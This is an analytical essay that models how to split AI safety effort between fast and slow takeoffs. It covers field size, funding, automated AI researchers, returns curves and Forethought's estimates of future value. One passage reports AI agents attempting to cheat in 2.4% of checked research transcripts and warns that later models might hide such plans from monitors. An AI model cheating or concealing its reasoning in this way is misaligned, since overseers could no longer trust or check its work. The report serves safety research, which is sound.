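Funding has grown much faster. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. The figures for the 13 funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another. Neither sum includes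 what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

Tripling the funding will not triple the research in the same year. Coefficient Giving is encouraging grantees to pay higher salaries and buy more computing power, says organisations need time to hire and expand, and cites its own shortage of staff as the main limit on what it can do. The number of people is therefore a safer measure of present effort than the funding, but the funding is a reason to expect that number to rise faster than the old trend.

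The choice between Cotton-Barratt's two models depends partly on what caused this growth. Coefficient Giving says its urgency comes mainly from rapid progress in AI and a possible wave of new donations. Earlier safety research did not directly cause either, so an extra researcher in 2020 probably caused only a small part of the increase. But the funder also hopes that organisations it supports now will be able to use later money well, which is the kind of growth the second model describes.

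Governments are still a small part of the total. The 2025 count lists 75 staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the American equivalent, together about an eighth of the field. Forethought expects no major US government investment in safety research if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. If that happens later, or if takeoff is slower, governments will have more time to notice the risk and increase spending, so most government work belongs in the baselines for late arrival and slow takeoff.

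Some relevant work comes from people who don't think of it as AI safety. A reader of *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt's announcement of his 2015 report, asked what work for early arrival would look like. Cotton-Barratt's examples included designing ways to contain an AI system, and he added that people in cybersecurity might already be doing some of the needed work. That work belongs in the baseline, weighted by how much of it would apply.

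### From a headcount to a baseline for each takeoff

If a fast and a slow takeoff begin on the same date, the same work will have been done before each. Their baselines can differ only in what people do during the takeoff and how useful that work is. A tenfold gap between the baselines is therefore harder to reach than it may seem.

Suppose the field has 1,400 people in 2026 and grows by 25% a year, and that a takeoff begins at the start of 2030. From the start of 2027 until then, people do about 6,700 researcher-years of safety work. A six-month takeoff adds 1,700 more, for a total of 8,400. A four-year takeoff adds 19,700, for a total of 26,400, which is only about three times the six-month total. If the field grows by 10% a year instead, the ratio is 2.4. Forethought gives 10–25% as the historical growth rate of the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money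 and staff. Counting work from before 2027 would lower both ratios.

With a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, the first unit of effort should go to that scenario only if the slow baseline is more than 2.3 times the fast one. Ordinary growth barely makes the slow baseline that large, so the case for preparing for a fast takeoff depends on something beyond ordinary growth increasing it further.

Better-aimed research could provide some of the increase. If work during the four-year takeoff were three times as useful as work done beforehand, and a six-month takeoff were too short for any such gain, the ratio would rise to about eight. A public mobilisation could provide far more, but a hundred times the 6,700 researcher-years done before the takeoff is 670,000, or about 170,000 people working full-time for four years. Governments have occasionally organised efforts of that size; a comment under the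 2025 headcount puts the Apollo programme at some 400,000 people. Otherwise, AI systems would have to do most of the work.

### AI workers as part of the baseline

AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, already do a good deal of AI research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday by mid-August, up from less than one before June. This measures how long the agents run, not how much they achieve, which varies widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports OpenAI's later finding that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of the tasks that involved writing code for running models.

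The evidence on safety work comes mostly from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described a first experiment in April, and in August the company published a broader one, in which Claude agents tried to correct ten kinds of failure in other models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it and tested the result. Their methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score, depending on the failure. On deception they averaged 85%, against 20% for six experienced safety researchers. The comparison favors the agents, because they could make over 150 attempts, while the people had up to eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results. But the agents' best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up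 to 4.7 times larger.

AI workers could do a great deal of safety research during a slow takeoff because nobody has to recruit or train them one at a time. Forethought notes that once an AI system can do a job, an employer can run as many copies as it can pay for. The amount of work they do before AI becomes far superhuman then depends on how many copies are running and for how long.

To see the effect on the baselines, suppose AI workers can do the equivalent of 36,000 researcher-years of safety work a year, a little over ten times what the human staff of 2030 would do in the calculation above. Suppose also that setting up the work takes the first three months of any takeoff. Both numbers are invented.

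| Researcher-years since the start of 2027 | Six-month takeoff | Four-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| People, before the takeoff | 6,700 | 6,700 |
| People, during the takeoff | 1,700 | 19,700 |
| AI workers, during the takeoff | 9,000 | 135,000 |
| Total | 17,400 | 161,400 |

The slow takeoff now has about nine times the baseline of the fast one, close to the ratio in the two-scenario example. Part of this difference comes from the set-up time, which takes up half of the shorter takeoff but only a sixteenth of the longer one. Without it, the ratio would be about six and a half. If the AI workforce also grew as companies bought more chips, the ratio would be higher.

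AI workers add to the work done in the fast takeoff too, roughly doubling the total, so each human researcher does a smaller share there as well. The fast takeoff can be the better choice for the first unit of effort even though both choices are worth less than they were before counting AI workers.

### What could keep AI workers from crowding the slow takeoff

Adding the AI row to the human rows treats a year of AI work as a substitute for a year of human work. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* discusses a common belief that rests on something like this: most of the safety work that matters will happen at "crunch time", so most of what people do now is marginal. The result is quite different if AI multiplies human work. Suppose the total is $M$ times the work people have done, because AI workers depend on people for their questions, methods and tests. If people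 have done $b$ and the decision-maker adds $x$, the returns curve becomes

$$k\ln\big(M(b+x)\big)=k\ln M+k\ln(b+x).$$

$M$ raises the chance of success but doesn't change the slope, which is still $k$ divided by the human total, so adding AI workers doesn't make an extra human researcher less valuable. The ratio of the baselines falls back from nine to about three, and the fast takeoff's advantage for the first unit drops from a factor of four to 1.35.

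Present evidence suggests that AI work is only partly a substitute for human work. At OpenAI, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over six months needed at least one human intervention, and people still decide which ideas to pursue. In the August experiment, Anthropic found that 98% of the agents' proposals against sycophancy used a single published technique, and the agents could work on a failure only if somebody had already built benchmarks for it. But the agents ran the research loop themselves and found better fixes than people proposed. AI work will probably become more of a substitute as models improve, but this may happen late in a takeoff, when less time remains.

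AI could also speed up capabilities research before safety research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* uses seven weighted factors to score how easily AI could accelerate five areas of each. Capabilities research averages 6.45 out of 10 and safety research 5.21, mainly because researchers can measure at once whether a model trains more efficiently, but have trouble telling whether a theory of alignment (how to make AI systems act as people intend) is any good. Alignment theory scores lowest of the ten areas, at 4.04, while evaluations of dangerous capabilities score 5.93. The author spent about a week on the model and warns that the results are sensitive to the weights. A commenter disagreed about the length of tasks, arguing that once AI can do week-long jobs, testing whether a new model is more capable will itself take a long time, whereas much safety work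 will still consist of short tasks. If the forecast is right, AI workers would add little to alignment theory until late in a takeoff, and the slow baseline for that work would stay much lower than the table suggests.

Developers may not be able to trust the work, either. Anthropic used another model to check about 1,600 transcripts from its August experiment and found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of them. It thinks it caught most of the cheating because the tested model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not. An AI system that wanted to undermine safety research would have more reason to hide its actions. People would then have to check the results, and the number of people available would limit how much AI work counted.

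Even trustworthy AI workers need computing power that companies could use for something else. When OpenAI restricted experiments on its newest model in August, the computing power allocated to those experiments fell by 59% in a week, and a rise in experiments on other models offset about 85% of the drop. A planner can't assume that a company with many AI workers will assign a large share of them to safety research.

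### Crowded and neglected work within one takeoff

A single baseline for each scenario also hides large differences between kinds of work. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* advises people preparing for a slow takeoff to identify the parts of the problem that industry will leave undone and help with those. Companies will almost certainly use their current models to help check the answers of new ones, because this is an obvious step and improves their products. They have less reason to prepare for failures that have not yet harmed them.

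Suppose the slow takeoff in the example contains two equally important problems, each with its own logarithmic curve of strength $k/2$. Others put 190 of the 200 units into the problem that companies care about and 10 into the other. The first unit added to the neglected problem is then worth $0.7\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac1{10}\,kV$, or $0.035\,kV$, more than twice its value in the fast takeoff. On the crowded problem it is worth only $0.0018\,kV$.

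## Estimating how far extra work changes the outcome

Planners who know the baseline effort can calculate what share of the total one more unit of work would be. To estimate how much that share would change the outcome, they also need the returns curve, which the two-scenario example assumes is logarithmic. Nobody can plot this curve from data, because the world will go through takeoff only once. The argument for a logarithmic curve instead starts from how little anyone knows about the difficulty of the problem.

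### Logarithmic returns from ignorance

In 2014, Cotton-Barratt asked how to value work on problems such as fusion power, whose difficulty people can't estimate even to within a factor of ten. He assumed that each problem has a fixed difficulty $D$, so that spending $D$ units of effort solves it completely and spending less achieves nothing. The returns curve would be a single step if $D$ were known. When $D$ is unknown, the chance of success after $z$ units is the probability that $D$ is no more than $z$, which rises gradually as $z$ grows.

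His rough test for this kind of ignorance is that no tenfold range of difficulty, such as 1,000 to 10,000, should hold more than 30% of the probability. Beliefs that pass the test can't bunch up much anywhere. Cotton-Barratt therefore approximated them by giving every doubling of difficulty the same probability, between a lowest plausible value $D_{\min}$ and a highest $D_{\max}$. Then

$$\text{chance of success by }z=\frac{\ln(z/D_{\min})}{\ln(D_{\max}/D_{\min})},\qquad\text{slope}=\frac{1}{z\,\ln(D_{\max}/D_{\min})}.$$

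This is the curve in the two-scenario example, with $k=1/\ln(D_{\max}/D_{\min})$. Suppose the difficulty is between 10 and 100,000 units. Each of the four tenfold ranges holds 25% of the probability, so these beliefs pass the test. Here $k$ is about 0.11, so doubling effort adds 7.5 percentage points.

Later that year Cotton-Barratt split tractability into parts. If people have already spent $z$ units without success, and there is a probability $p$ that some amount up to $D_{\max}$ would be enough, then

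$$k=\theta\times\frac{p}{\ln(D_{\max}/z)}.$$

The factor $\theta$ corrects for problems that don't fit the model, especially those where success isn't plausible at the present level of effort. Sending people to other stars has a tiny $\theta$, for example, whereas a perpetual motion machine has a tiny $p$. For most other problems, he concluded, tractability matters less than scale or neglectedness, because the hardest number to guess, $D_{\max}$, appears only inside a logarithm.

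*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, an essay from April 2026, estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000–30,000 person-years of work, and that all the rocketry leading up to and including the Apollo programme took about 3.5 million. Its estimate for AI safety so far is 3,600–27,000, with a middle value of about 10,000. To use these figures in the formula, suppose there is a 30% chance that no amount of such work would be enough, and that otherwise the total needed is between 10,000 and 3.5 million person-years. Then $k$ is about 0.12, and doubling the work done so far adds 8 percentage points to the chance of success. Raising the upper limit tenfold, to 35 million, lowers that only to 6 points.

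The person-year figures are rough estimates that the author got from language models, and two of the models gave ranges for AI safety that did not overlap. Most of the steam-engine total is routine work by boiler inspectors, which is a poor guide to how long research takes. The essay also considers the view that alignment resembles P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In that case, the missing idea might be so abstract that hardly anyone could look for it, and hiring thousands more people would barely help. The author finds this a little implausible, but if it is true, $p$ should be much lower.

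### Where the argument from ignorance fails

Knowing a limit on the difficulty changes the curve near that limit. Cotton-Barratt describes a project that includes a predictable chore taking 1,000 units of effort. The project can't succeed with less than that, however uncertain the rest of the work is. In another case, people know a slow method that would certainly work with 100,000 units, and they hope to find a quicker one. Returns are then roughly logarithmic until effort approaches 100,000, where the chance of success jumps.

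A lower limit on the work needed could matter a lot for a fast takeoff. If success requires at least 200 units of work, a baseline of 20 plus all 100 of the planner's units still falls short, and every unit the planner allocates there is wasted. A mistake about the lowest plausible difficulty can mean the work has no value, whereas a similar, tenfold mistake about the highest changes $k$ by perhaps a third.

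Past failures also give some evidence about difficulty, but less than the effort spent might suggest. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who thinks up approaches, some valid and some hopeless, to a problem that may be easy or hard. When an approach fails, the solver can't tell whether the approach was bad or the problem is hard. The best policy alternates between trying new approaches and going back to abandoned ones, which would never make sense if the solver knew the difficulty.

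Suppose, as an invented example, that each approach has a 50% chance of being valid and the problem has a 50% chance of being hard. A year of work on a valid approach has an 80% chance of success if the problem is easy and a 20% chance if it is hard. If five years of work on five different approaches all fail, the probability that the problem is hard rises to 88%. If all five years go into one approach and fail, it rises only to 57%, because the most likely explanation is that the approach was invalid. So a planner who wants to learn from the safety field's record has to know how varied the work was. In Anthropic's sycophancy experiment, for example, the proposals were nearly uniform, so people learned more about one technique than about the problem.

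### From one problem to a field

AI safety covers many problems, and Cotton-Barratt extended the argument from single problems to whole fields. Suppose the difficulties of a field's problems are spread evenly over several factors of ten, and hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones. Then about as many problems have difficulty 10–100 as have difficulty 100–1,000. Solving the harder group takes ten times as much effort and produces about the same benefit. If people solve the easy problems first, each doubling of total effort therefore adds about the same benefit. Unlike the argument for a single problem, this one implies a pattern that people could observe afterwards.

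The order in which people tackle the problems has only a moderate effect. Returns are still roughly logarithmic if people choose problems by benefit per unit of work, and they fall more slowly if people work on all the problems at once. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of work, logarithmic returns would halve the value of a further unit. When people work on everything in parallel, that value falls only by a factor of 1.4, because the same workforce concentrates on fewer and fewer unsolved problems. With 200 problems the factor is 1.9. He doubted that real fields behave like this, since answering research questions usually raises new ones.

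The approximation is weakest when a field is just starting or nearly finished, and it fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others. The argument for it also depends on adding up the benefits of separate solutions, which may not work for AI safety. If preventing a takeover requires monitoring, containment and training methods all to work, solving the two easiest may be worth little until somebody solves the third. The hardest necessary part then largely determines how much work is needed, and the planner again faces a single problem of unknown difficulty.

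### Other returns curves

Other beliefs about the problem lead to other curves.

| Returns curve | Marginal value at total effort $z$ | What the planner believes |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Proportional to $1/z$ | The difficulty could lie anywhere across several factors of ten |
| Power law | Proportional to $1/z^{\eta}$ | Mediocre opportunities outnumber good ones in a fixed ratio |
| Threshold | Zero, except where effort reaches the required total | The required total is known, and anything less is useless |
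| S-shaped | Rises, then falls | There is a best guess at the difficulty, with some doubt on either side |

The exponent $\eta$ in the power law measures how quickly good opportunities run out. Suppose people take the best ones first, and that each time they halve their standard, the total amount they can usefully spend doubles. Then $\eta=1$, the same slope as logarithmic returns. If the amount quadruples, $\eta$ is one half and returns diminish more slowly. In the two-scenario example, the first unit of effort is $\tfrac37\times10^{\eta}$ times as valuable in the fast takeoff as in the slow one. This ratio is 4.3 when $\eta$ is 1 and 1.4 when $\eta$ is one half. When $\eta$ is below about 0.37, the slow takeoff is the better choice because its higher probability outweighs its lower neglectedness.

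If returns have a threshold, planners have to compare whole plans, because comparing the first unit of work in each scenario is useless. Suppose a fast takeoff needs exactly 100 units of work and others will do 20. The planner's work then has no effect until the 80th unit, which produces the entire benefit. Cotton-Barratt's model also has a threshold, so threshold and logarithmic curves can describe the same problem. Planners should expect threshold returns if they know the required total to within a few percent, and roughly logarithmic returns if they can't place it within a factor of a thousand. If they know a little more than that, they should draw an S-shaped curve that is steepest near their best guess.

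### The log-odds rule

Christiano proposed a version of the S-shaped curve in an online exchange with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In his model, alignment succeeds if the quality of the research is above some required level. Nobody knows exactly how good the research will be, so Christiano assumes that its quality follows a logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve. Better work shifts the whole distribution upwards.

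If $q$ is the current chance of success, the odds are $q/(1-q)$, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. Under Christiano's assumption, each unit of research quality adds the same amount to the log-odds, however high the required level is. A small gain in log-odds changes the probability by

$$\frac{dq}{d(\text{log-odds})}=q(1-q).$$

This is 0.25 when $q$ is 50%, and 0.0099 when $q$ is 1% or 99%. The same improvement in research therefore does about 25 times as much good when the chance of success is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%.

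Christiano likes log-odds partly because they help people with very different expectations agree about a piece of work. In his example, one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and another at 99%. A major research success might lower the first estimate to 10% and the second to 98%. The odds of success then rise by a factor of 2.25 for the first person and 2.02 for the second, so they nearly agree about what the research achieved, even though the first person's estimate fell by ten times as many percentage points. They still disagree about how far the world was from safety to begin with.

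The log-odds rule can be used to test the common advice to work on scenarios where success is still possible, which Delaney calls "playing to your outs" and applies to arrival dates. People who think disaster is very likely might do more good by preparing for a late arrival, where the chance of success is better. Delaney also lists an opposite reason, "firefighting", which applies if disaster is unlikely overall. Most of the remaining risk then probably lies in early arrivals, so people should work on those. An example with two planners who agree on the probabilities of fast and slow takeoffs can show that the rule produces both pieces of advice.

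| | Chance of success, fast and slow | $p\,q(1-q)$, fast | $p\,q(1-q)$, slow | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 1% and 20% | 0.003 | 0.112 | Slow, by 38 to 1 |
| Optimist | 50% and 95% | 0.075 | 0.033 | Fast, by 2.3 to 1 |

Both planners think a slow takeoff is safer, but they should work on different scenarios. The pessimist should work on the slow takeoff, because they think a fast one would very likely go badly even with extra work. The optimist already expects a slow takeoff to go well, so their extra work would make more difference in a fast one.

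People who follow this advice can easily slip into assuming that whatever success requires is true. Christiano thinks this habit often ruins a plan from the start. Someone who makes five convenient assumptions, each with an even chance of being right, has a plan for about 3% of possible futures. The log-odds rule doesn't require such assumptions, and it gives a scenario with a 1% chance of success only one twenty-fifth of the maximum weight.

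That weight depends heavily on the assumed spread of results. With a normal distribution, the weight at a 1% chance is one fifteenth of the maximum. With a Cauchy distribution, which allows for much larger surprises, it is about one thousandth of the maximum, because a 1% chance then means the expected quality is extremely far below the required level. Nobody knows which spread is right, so the rule is more useful for comparing scenarios with a 30% and a 70% chance than for deciding whether to give up on one with a 1% chance.

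### When neglectedness and the log-odds rule disagree

Suppose that in the two-scenario example, success is 10% likely in the fast takeoff and 70% likely in the slow one.

| Rule | Fast | Slow | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability × $q(1-q)$ | 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.027 | 0.7 × 0.21 = 0.147 | Slow, by 5.4 to 1 |
| Probability ÷ baseline | 0.3 ÷ 20 = 0.0150 | 0.7 ÷ 200 = 0.0035 | Fast, by 4.3 to 1 |
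| Probability × $q(1-q)$ ÷ baseline | 0.00135 | 0.00074 | Fast, by 1.8 to 1 |

The first two rules disagree because each leaves something out. Christiano's describes what a unit of research quality does for the chance of success, and contains nothing about how much effort that unit costs. Neglectedness concerns the cost and ignores how close the outcome is. Multiplying them combines the two steps from effort to success:

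$$\frac{dq}{dx}=\underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{quality to success}}\times\underbrace{\frac{a}{b+x}}_{\text{effort to quality}}$$

Here quality is measured in log-odds, $b+x$ is total effort, and $a$ is a constant.

The multiplication is valid only if each doubling of effort adds the same amount of quality, because only then is the gain from one more unit of effort inversely proportional to the effort already there. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the ratio favors the slow takeoff by 1.7 to 1. If quality rises in direct proportion to effort, the baselines don't matter and the ratio favors the slow takeoff by the full 5.4 to 1. The result also requires $a$ to be the same in both takeoffs, which it won't be if doubling the staff improves research less when they have only six months to coordinate.

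The rules can be combined without counting the fast takeoff's neglectedness twice, even if success is unlikely there because too little work gets done. This is because $q$ gives the planner's position on the curve, while the baseline determines how far each extra unit of work moves them along it. A single curve can produce both chances of success. With $a$ at about 1.3 and an even chance of success at 105 units, 20 units of work give a 10% chance and 200 units give 70%. On that view, the problem is equally hard in both takeoffs, and people do less work before the end of a fast one. A planner who thinks the fast takeoff is also harder should expect a chance lower than 10%, or explain why $a$ is smaller.

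The original example used the same $k$ for both takeoffs, but the combined rule uses $0.09a$ for the fast takeoff and $0.21a$ for the slow one. Under this rule, the fast takeoff is less than half as tractable as the slow one.

### Whether work goes further in some scenarios

Direct arguments about tractability mostly compare early and late arrivals of advanced AI. Some of them carry over to takeoff speed and others don't.

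The most common argument for focusing on early arrival is predictability. If advanced AI comes soon, it will probably resemble today's models, and Delaney and Greenblatt both think people can aim their work better when less has changed. Greenblatt adds that people think more clearly about events they can picture. One reply, from the discussion Kokotajlo started in 2020, is that people will understand advanced AI best in the last few years before it arrives, whenever that is, so a late arrival may only postpone the well-aimed work. That reply is more useful to a funder who can wait than to a researcher choosing a project this year. The argument is weaker still when applied to takeoff speed. Even if AI matches humans next year using familiar methods, the far more capable systems of a few months later may work quite differently, and researchers would have had hardly any time to study the stages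 in between.

Another argument for focusing on short timelines is access to the leading developers. Participants in the 2020 discussion pointed out that they knew which companies would probably build advanced AI if it came soon, and that people worried about safety already worked there. Forethought likewise thinks companies are more likely to adopt new safety methods on short timelines, and that this influence will shrink if governments take over AI projects or China takes the lead. A reader of Greenblatt's case for short timelines objected that these companies exist to build advanced AI and will not slow down however many sympathetic people they employ. Delaney notes that many people in the field are junior now and will have more influence later, and that a future US administration may be more willing to regulate AI than the present one.

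Access depends more on the date of takeoff than on its speed. A fast takeoff in 2045 might happen inside a project where nobody from today's safety field works. But if takeoff is both early and fast, existing contacts matter more because nobody has time to make new ones.

Extra work may change the outcome more in a slow takeoff, where Forethought expects institutions to get more warning of each problem before they need the solution. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that these warnings also raise the baseline effort, which may leave less for an additional researcher to do. Forethought similarly argues that if AI arrives late, the risk is lower, so there is less of it to reduce. If success is already 95% likely, all further work combined can add at most five percentage points.

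Greenblatt uses this to argue for favoring early-arrival scenarios, because he thinks riskier worlds usually offer more leverage. Under the log-odds rule, leverage rises with risk only until the chance of success falls to 50%. The value of $q(1-q)$ rises from 0.09 at a 90% chance of success to 0.25 at 50%, then falls back to 0.09 at 10%. Greenblatt acknowledges that his claim depends on his own estimate of the risk.

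One worry in 2020 was that AI built soon would use scaled-up versions of existing methods, which seemed hard to make safe, whereas a later system might have a more transparent design. Forethought now suggests that current methods may be unusually safe, because models trained on human writing learn a great deal about human values, which a system trained from scratch to win strategy games would not. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* is also less pessimistic than its author was five years ago, mainly because of the properties of language models. If these views are right, they are a reason to think alignment is easier, rather than harder, when AI arrives early.

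Slow projects can start now, so a longer takeoff doesn't necessarily give them more time. Delaney mentions international agreements in which each step has to wait for the one before, and Forethought mentions outreach to high-school students and support for early-career politicians. A fast takeoff in 2040 would leave fourteen years for such projects, more than a four-year takeoff starting in 2028. Only work that needs the advanced systems themselves, such as experiments on them, gains specifically from a longer takeoff.

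Timelines also affect the value of money and people's work differently. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, Forethought thinks capable people will be scarce and tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well. For reducing the risk of AI takeover, it sees the most leverage in timelines of two to ten years, where people who can start direct work immediately should focus on the shorter end and funders on the longer end. So a researcher and a foundation with identical beliefs about AI should still use different values of $k$.

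Delaney finds the arguments for early arrival slightly stronger overall and suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's forecast. None of the arguments is quantified, but the combined rule shows how large an effect would change the answer. The rule favours the fast takeoff by 1.8 to 1, so a unit of work would have to go about twice as far in the slow takeoff to reverse it. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt collected relevance ratios for arrival dates. Applied to takeoff speed, the median ratio of 1.5 would widen the fast takeoff's lead to 2.8 to 1, while the lowest, 0.5, would be just enough to put the first unit of work into the slow takeoff.

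## Comparing what success is worth in each scenario

The two-scenario example gives success the same value, $V$, after a fast takeoff and after a slow one, but the values may differ. Preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is worth more if people then build a good world than if they fall under a dictatorship or fight a ruinous war. The scenario where success leads to a better future should get a larger $V_s$, and so more of the budget.

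In their January 2026 note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor tried to estimate this difference, though for arrival dates rather than takeoff speeds.

### Avoiding takeover and improving what follows

The note uses a version of the model in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which approximates the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers. One is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and the other is how good the future will be if people avoid that loss. MacAskill and Taylor narrow the first number to the chance of avoiding AI takeover, $P$. They call the second $K$ and measure it on a scale where 0 is the future after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. The newsletter edition of the note, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives the value of an action as

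$$\Delta EV=(P_x-P_b)\,K_b+P_x\,(K_x-K_b),$$

where $b$ marks the values without the action and $x$ the values with it. The first term is "takeover impact", the gain from making a takeover less likely. The second is "trajectory impact", the gain from making the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a coup that uses AI. Because a takeover scores zero, $K_b$ is the $V_s$ of the general formula.

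Suppose $P$ is 80% and $K$ is 0.2. Raising $P$ by one percentage point adds $0.01\times0.2=0.002$. Raising $K$ by 0.01 adds $0.8\times0.01=0.008$, or four times as much, though it might also take far more resources. The difference is larger under MacAskill's own estimates. In Forethought's series on better futures, he puts the chance of surviving this century above 80% but expects the surviving future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible ones.

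People who argue for working on short timelines usually compare scenarios only by how far they could reduce the risk, $P_x-P_b$. MacAskill and Taylor's main point is that $K_b$ may also differ between scenarios.

### Three arrival dates

The milestone in their scenarios is AI that can do all AI research and development.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Almost certainly a current US company | Probably the US, perhaps through a new company or a government project, with China a serious possibility | The US or China, about equally likely |
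| The world by then | Much like today, with little AI in government or most industries | A decade of experience with AI at today's level or above | AI deeply integrated into the economy |
| Progress afterwards | Rapid, driven mainly by software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |

Forethought suggests several ways a later arrival could improve the future. Institutions would have more warning of each danger and more help from AI dealing with it, which matters most for dangers that nearly everybody wants to avoid, such as pandemics. Science and philosophy would have another eight to eighteen years to advance. Governments could get used to AI tools, although the same tools would help people spread misinformation and design weapons. MacAskill and Taylor weakly expect the benefits to be larger than the harms.

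A later arrival also has disadvantages. China is more likely to lead, which would probably make extreme concentration of power more likely. The world would also spend more years in a period when AI makes engineered pandemics or a great-power war more likely but can't yet prevent them.

### The four factors

To estimate $K$, MacAskill and Taylor assume that nearly all the expected value lies in "near-best" futures, and that any one of a few failures in the next century would very probably rule out such a future. $K$ is then roughly the chance of avoiding all these failures. Each estimate in the table assumes that society has already avoided a takeover and the failures in the rows above, so multiplying the four estimates gives the chance of avoiding them all.

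| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Empowering good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or aggregation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
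| **Product as published** | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| **Product recalculated** | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

They set a fifth factor, the chance that a world which clears these hurdles reaches a near-best future, to 1 at every date. They had no strong opinion on how this chance varies by date, and if it doesn't vary, it cancels out of the comparison.

**Concentration of power.** This means fewer than 20 people controlling almost all of the world's resources. The estimates depend on which country, if any, gets a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Taylor gives China a 10%, 30% and 50% chance of one at the three dates, with about a 50% chance of extreme concentration if that happens. The US gets 85%, 55% and 35%, with a coup risk of 22%, 10% and 7%. For 2027 the total risk is

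$$0.10\times0.50+0.85\times0.22\approx0.24,$$

which leaves 76%. By 2035 the American part of the risk has fallen from 19 percentage points to about 6, while the Chinese part has risen from 5 to 15. By 2045 the Chinese part alone is 25 points. MacAskill's numbers follow the same pattern. He puts the risk of extreme concentration at 50% under a dominant China and at 10–20%, depending on the date, under a dominant US.

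One reader of the note called the premise that the US will lose its lead almost completely unexplained. MacAskill and Taylor argue that China may learn to make advanced chips itself, and that a later takeoff will probably depend more on expanding chip production, which China may do faster. Those reasons support some rise in China's chance of leading, but hardly a figure as precise as 50%. If China's chance stayed at 10% and the US got the difference, Taylor's final figures would rise to about 0.30 for 2035 and 0.19 for 2045. The order of the dates would stay the same, although this calculation understates the effect because a Chinese lead also lowers some of the later factors.

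The main other catastrophes are war and engineered pandemics. The estimates vary by three points or less across dates, and MacAskill says this factor has little effect on the result. By Taylor's reasoning, the danger of war may be greatest at intermediate takeoff speeds. In a very sudden takeoff, one country might be far ahead before its rivals noticed a reason to fight, while a very slow one would leave time for treaties.

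**Good-enough values.** Taylor thinks it more likely than not that enough of the people with power will start out with values that careful reflection would turn into the right ones. MacAskill puts the chance below 20%. He gives some weight to a demanding standard that only people already sympathetic to utilitarianism, the view that one should do the most good overall, would meet. Both think the chance falls as power passes to fewer people, even if the group still has more than 20 members.

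Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) explains why so much depends on values. It starts by claiming that only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the achievable value, unless people make serious, coordinated efforts to reach them. This doesn't make great futures very unlikely, because people may aim for them. Aeroplanes are common even though few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, because engineers aim for those few.

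Reflection can fail even among people with promising values, who may lock those values in too early or adopt ideas that corrupt them. Aggregation fails when groups with different values can't reach a good compromise, perhaps because some make threats or because the majority bans what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* describes compromise and trade between such groups as a possible route to a near-best future when moral agreement is only partial.

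MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about this factor. An open society seems more likely to let the best ideas win, but AI might make manipulative ideas so powerful that only state control of information could keep them out. That would favour worlds led by China. Taylor also points out a selection effect. A society that has avoided takeover, coups and catastrophe after an early, rapid takeoff has passed harder tests than one that had decades to prepare. It is probably more competent, so its chance of passing the last test should be higher.

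### The results and how firm they are

Taylor and MacAskill both find that success is worth most in 2035. The 2035 future is 1.29 times as valuable as the 2027 one by Taylor's published figures, and 1.54 times as valuable by MacAskill's. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore prefer the 2027 scenario only if they could cut it there by more than 1.29 points, using Taylor's figures, or 1.54 points, using MacAskill's. The 2035 future is also worth more than the 2045 one, with published ratios of 1.93 for Taylor and 1.58 for MacAskill.

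Taylor's four factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14, and rounding each factor to the nearest percent can't account for the gap. Using 0.157 lowers Taylor's ratio of 2035 to 2045 from 1.93 to 1.75. MacAskill's rises slightly, to 1.62, when calculated without intermediate rounding. The ratios of 2035 to 2027 hardly change, at 1.31 for Taylor and 1.56 for MacAskill. Both still rank 2035 first, 2027 second and 2045 last, though MacAskill's values for 2027 and 2045 are nearly equal.

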